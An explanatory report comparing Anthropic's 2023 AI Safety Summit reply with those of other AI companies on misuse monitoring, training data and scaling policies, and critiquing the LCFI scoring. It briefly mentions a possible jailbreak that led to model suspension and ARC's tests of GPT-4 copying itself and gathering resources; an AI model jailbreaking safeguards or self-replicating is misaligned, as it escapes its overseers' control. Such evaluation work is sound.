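Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* described a team that enforced the company's rules with automated systems and human review. The systems tracked violations and triggered action when a user passed certain thresholds. Staff decided difficult cases and regularly checked whether the classifiers were labelling content correctly. Anthropic also said it shared information with governments or other laboratories about sufficiently serious violations on other platforms. It gave no figures for violations or bans, and did not mention emergency withdrawal.

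Anthropic now has stronger filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, which check both requests and answers against written rules. The newest version also examines activity inside the model. In July 2026 Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for that version.

It also separates users by trust, much as the government suggested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

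In June 2026, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a possible jailbreak. IT Pro reported that Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic could evidently withdraw a model in an emergency, though in this case the government forced the decision.

### Data

The last heading concerned training data. The government wanted companies to check it for dangerous material, such as information about building weapons, and for private information, bias and abuse. It also wanted them to let outsiders examine the data, and to check any datasets that customers used for further training.

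Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* covers users' data instead, apparently because the company took "data input" to mean what people type into Claude. It kept that data for the following periods:

| Period | What Anthropic kept |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Prompts and answers from business products and the API (the service through which developers use Claude), unless the customer agreed otherwise |
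| 90 days | Prompts and answers from consumer and trial products; also business prompts that might break its rules, with their answers |
| Up to 2 years | Consumer and trial prompts flagged by its safety classifiers, with their answers |
| 7 years | The classifiers' scores, for all products |
| 10 years | Data linked to feedback, bug reports or similar submissions made with the user's consent |

There were exceptions for conversations that users chose to save, for legal requirements and for enforcing Anthropic's rules. Anthropic could also keep anonymised data for longer.

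Some of this would have been relevant under the misuse heading, where the UK government asked companies to balance privacy against the need for old records when investigating abuse. But it was almost useless as an answer about training data, because Anthropic did not say what data it had trained Claude on, whether anyone had checked that data for dangerous content, or what it had removed.

The only part that mentioned training was about users' own conversations. Anthropic said it would not train on business customers' API data without explicit permission. For consumer and trial products, users had to opt in, for example by sending feedback, unless their conversations were flagged for a safety review. Anthropic could use flagged conversations to improve its enforcement systems.

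Anthropic reversed this default for consumers in August 2025. It can now train on their chats unless they opt out in their account settings. This matters because many people never change a default setting. The 2023 page is now out of date on one of the few points that directly affected ordinary users.

Anthropic still discloses little about its training data. It says on its Transparency Hub that it cleans its data and applies safety filters to "some of our datasets", including filters for child sexual abuse material. It also says its web crawler identifies itself and respects website owners' instructions not to collect their pages. It does not mention outside audits of the data or searching it for information about weapons. Its system cards add a short account of training. The card for Mythos Preview has about one page on training data and methods, and Mowshowitz found no meaningful change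 in the training summary for Mythos 5.2.

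## How did the reply compare with those of other companies, and how was it scored?

Reviewers ranked Anthropic's reply first or joint first, mainly because Anthropic was the only company with a finished scaling policy. On most other subjects, at least one competitor told the government more.

All the companies were answering a letter from Donelan. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has a question above each answer, apparently copied from that letter. On scaling, the government asked for "any draft or enacted policy documents" that guided decisions about more capable models, including the conditions under which a company would think it unsafe to continue. On data, it asked how companies collected and managed data at every stage, starting with pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. If Anthropic received the same questions, its decision to write only about users' conversations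 is harder to explain. But the letters may have differed, since Google DeepMind wrote that the government had asked it about seven areas, not nine.

### Scaling policies

Anthropic sent the government a policy that was already in force. The other companies described unfinished work, relied on a partner or avoided the question.

Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) contains the most detailed of the unfinished plans. DeepMind was considering a range of risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. Before training a model, it would assign a category by comparing the model's expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving a margin for error. During training, staff would check that the model was not doing much better than expected. After training, a team that wanted looser safeguards would have to persuade an expert committee. DeepMind did not say which abilities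 would put a model in a higher category, or when it would stop training. It also used "frontier" to mean the next generation of models, so the plan did not cover models it had already released.

OpenAI was writing what it then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. It planned to track four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. In the meantime, a Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model, but it did not decide whether to train a model.

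Microsoft described the same board and referred the government to OpenAI's unfinished policy for the rest. It also supported a globally coordinated licensing system for highly capable models, which would have given regulators much more power than the voluntary guidance did.

Amazon answered the scaling question in one paragraph. It wrote that its Titan models added no safety risk beyond that of internet access, and that researchers still needed to agree on what a "capability" was. Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) mentions no thresholds or conditions for pausing. Meta relied instead on the White House commitments, which it praised in almost the same words in four answers.

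Inflection was building a "personal AI" meant to be a companion and assistant. Its reply, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), is dated 30 October, three days after the others appeared.

### Where other companies told the government more

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI reported what its outside testers had found, so officials could learn something about the actual level of danger from its answer. The testers concluded that GPT-4 could shorten research into chemical, biological and nuclear weapons compared with ordinary search tools, in some cases by several hours. They also found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them. ARC, which had also tested Anthropic's models, found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources.

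Three competitors also described their training data, which Anthropic did not:

- **Google DeepMind:** Anyone who wanted to use data for research, including to train a frontier model, had to send a request to a dedicated data team. The team reviewed the data's origin, content and licence with help from ethics, security and legal staff, and could have it filtered before use.
- **OpenAI:** The company named three sources: public web pages, licensed material, and information from users and human trainers. It filtered out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information.
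- **Amazon:** Staff checked datasets for bias, toxic content and legal problems before adding them to the training data for Titan.

Amazon's answer on security was far more detailed than Anthropic's. Employees who did not normally work in a data centre had to give a business reason for entering, and Amazon limited how long they could stay and which parts they could reach. A second engineer had to inspect code before a programmer could add it, and a team that included former police investigators looked for insider threats. These were mostly general protections for Amazon's cloud business, but they also covered the weights of its Titan models.

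Meta's reply differed from the rest because Meta let outsiders download the weights of Llama 2, its main language model. Under the heading on monitoring misuse, it wrote only "See response above", referring to its answer on vulnerabilities. There it listed ways to report problems and defended open release, arguing that thousands of outside developers can find and fix risks more quickly. Meta accepted that open release does not suit every model. The argument has some force for finding flaws, but it does not solve misuse, because Meta cannot watch what people do with the model or take it back once they have copied the weights. Meta's promise to protect weights covered only unreleased models.

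### The LCFI review

The LCFI reviewers scored the companies' replies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues assembled a group of 15 people, including AI safety researchers, forecasters and experts on regulation and security. For each of the 42 practices, they gave a company two points if its reply met the practice, one if it might have, and none if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score independently.

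The table sets the results beside the rankings by Soares and Gray in MIRI's review. The points are worked back from the published percentages.

| Company | LCFI score | Approximate points | LCFI grade | Soares's ranking | Gray's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | 2 | Joint 1 |
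| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic did particularly well on capability scaling because it had published the RSP. It lost points mainly on data. DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly on scaling, and Meta mainly on security and misuse.

No company followed the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data, or the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. DeepMind came close to the second, as it was considering tracking riskier models after release so that it could roll them back. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. All of them followed the practice of conducting safety research, but the reviewers suspected that this practice was defined too vaguely to be useful.

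### How much the lead means

Anthropic led DeepMind and Microsoft by about six points, the equivalent of three practices fully met. The scaling area alone could account for that lead. The reviewers said OpenAI had not yet made clear whether it would set risk thresholds in advance, add safeguards at each one and prepare to pause. If Anthropic got full marks for these three practices and OpenAI got none, they would account for six of the seven points separating the two companies. The published article gives only total scores, so scaling could account for fewer points if OpenAI earned some half marks, or more if it also lost points on other scaling practices.

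OpenAI published the missing policy, its Preparedness Framework, less than two months later. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. On the assumption above, full marks for the three practices would have raised OpenAI from 62 points to 68, one behind Anthropic. Anthropic deserved credit for publishing first, but its lead in published policy might not have lasted until the end of the year.

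Anthropic's score also looks generous for such a short reply. The reviewers said Anthropic had missed three practices on training data, as well as the two that no company met. If it scored nothing on those five, it must have earned 69 of the 74 points available for the other 37, or 93%. Even if it got half marks on all five, it must have earned 86% on the rest. Yet its answers on security, model reporting, research and misuse were very brief. The scorers may have given credit for documents that Anthropic linked to, or read its general statements charitably.

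The reviewers seem to have been stricter with Amazon. They took points off partly because Amazon did not mention model cards. But Amazon described its "AI Service Cards", which cover a service's intended uses, limitations and performance, and said it was developing one for Titan. These are effectively model cards. The reviewers also called Amazon's reply "quite short", although it is longer than OpenAI's.

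The method has several more general weaknesses:

- **It scored what companies wrote.** A company could gain points by describing a practice well and lose them by leaving out something it already did. For a policy on future models there was little else to judge, but for security the difference matters a great deal.
- **It counted every practice equally.** Preparing to pause the development of a dangerous model was worth the same two points as doing some safety research.
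- **It rewarded vagueness.** A company whose reply left the scorers unsure about all 42 practices would have scored 50%, more than Meta.
- **It treated a menu as a list of requirements.** A company could have had good reasons for leaving some practices out.
- **It marked answers to one set of questions against another.** The letter, as Amazon reproduced it, did not ask about outside scrutiny of training data or withdrawing a model quickly. It is not surprising that no company met those two practices.

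The last point affects all six companies, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking. The one-point gap between OpenAI and the two companies above it is too small to mean anything, but the gap of about 20 points between OpenAI and Meta is much harder to dismiss.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review and asked for criticism and more detailed analyses. They also published their scoring spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores and see the effect on the totals. This was sensible because the scoring involved many judgement calls, though people are more likely to repeat a single percentage than to open the spreadsheet.

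### Soares and Gray's reading

The LCFI group checked whether the replies matched the government's guidance, while Soares and Gray considered whether the policies were any good. Soares thought none came close to adequate, because every company was still imposing huge and unnecessary risks on the public. He would have given them all an F, though some "a much higher F grade than others".

Soares put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI, mainly because Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 models more seriously in its RSP than OpenAI did in its reply. Gray thought the two were about equally good, but expected the comparison to depend on OpenAI's unpublished policy. Gray praised OpenAI for admitting that current methods of controlling AI would not work on systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had set itself four years to solve this problem. Gray thought the plan wildly unrealistic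 but liked that it could be proved wrong.

They placed DeepMind well behind these two. Soares dismissed its reply as "low-content corporate platitudes", which is too harsh, since the reply included a step-by-step plan for assessing models. Soares had at first ranked it below Microsoft's too, until Gray pointed out that DeepMind discussed catastrophic dangers such as bioweapons. Gray added that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks. This was not quite right, since Microsoft said that outside testing of highly capable models it might train would cover biosecurity. But it mentioned this only briefly in a long discussion of testing, so Gray's broader impression was reasonable.

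Gray's most useful criticism of Anthropic concerned security. Gray described the company as "aspirational about security" and doubted that its protections were as impressive as Amazon's, because it could cite only its calls for stronger security at AI companies, while established technology companies had decades of experience. The LCFI method could not capture this difference well, because a good statement of intent could earn the same two points as a long record of protecting data.

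Soares and Gray therefore gave some weight to what they already knew about each company's record, but readers cannot check that knowledge as easily as they can check a score against a published reply. Their rankings are informed opinions, and Soares admitted that he had only skimmed the texts.

Even so, all three rankings put Anthropic first or joint first, Amazon fifth and Meta last. They disagree mainly about OpenAI, which Soares and Gray placed well above DeepMind and Microsoft but the LCFI group placed level with them. Anthropic's high position therefore did not depend on the LCFI scoring system, though the size of its lead probably did.

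### Later comparisons

Scaling policies soon stopped being unusual. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. As AWSInsider (2024) reported, signatories had to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They were supposed to publish their policies by the February 2025 summit in France.

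Meta did so that month. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), it presented its new framework as fulfilling its Seoul commitment and continued to defend open release. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, including all six in the LCFI review.

Nine of the twelve policies defined dangerous levels of capability, and eight set conditions for halting development. Among the original six companies' policies, only Amazon's lacked these conditions. METR counted Anthropic among the eight based on a version of the RSP from before Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. A reviewer using the LCFI method today would find it much harder to distinguish the companies by whether they had a policy.

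Anthropic still tends to come first. In July 2026 it received the highest grade in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index, experts rate nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover current harms and how companies are governed as well as written policies. This breadth partly addresses the objection that the 2023 review looked only at what companies wrote.

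Anthropic received a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where a plain A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Soares had ranked these four companies in the same order in 2023. The index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for information sharing, and its worst was a D+ for existential safety, where no company did better. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute also found the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful.
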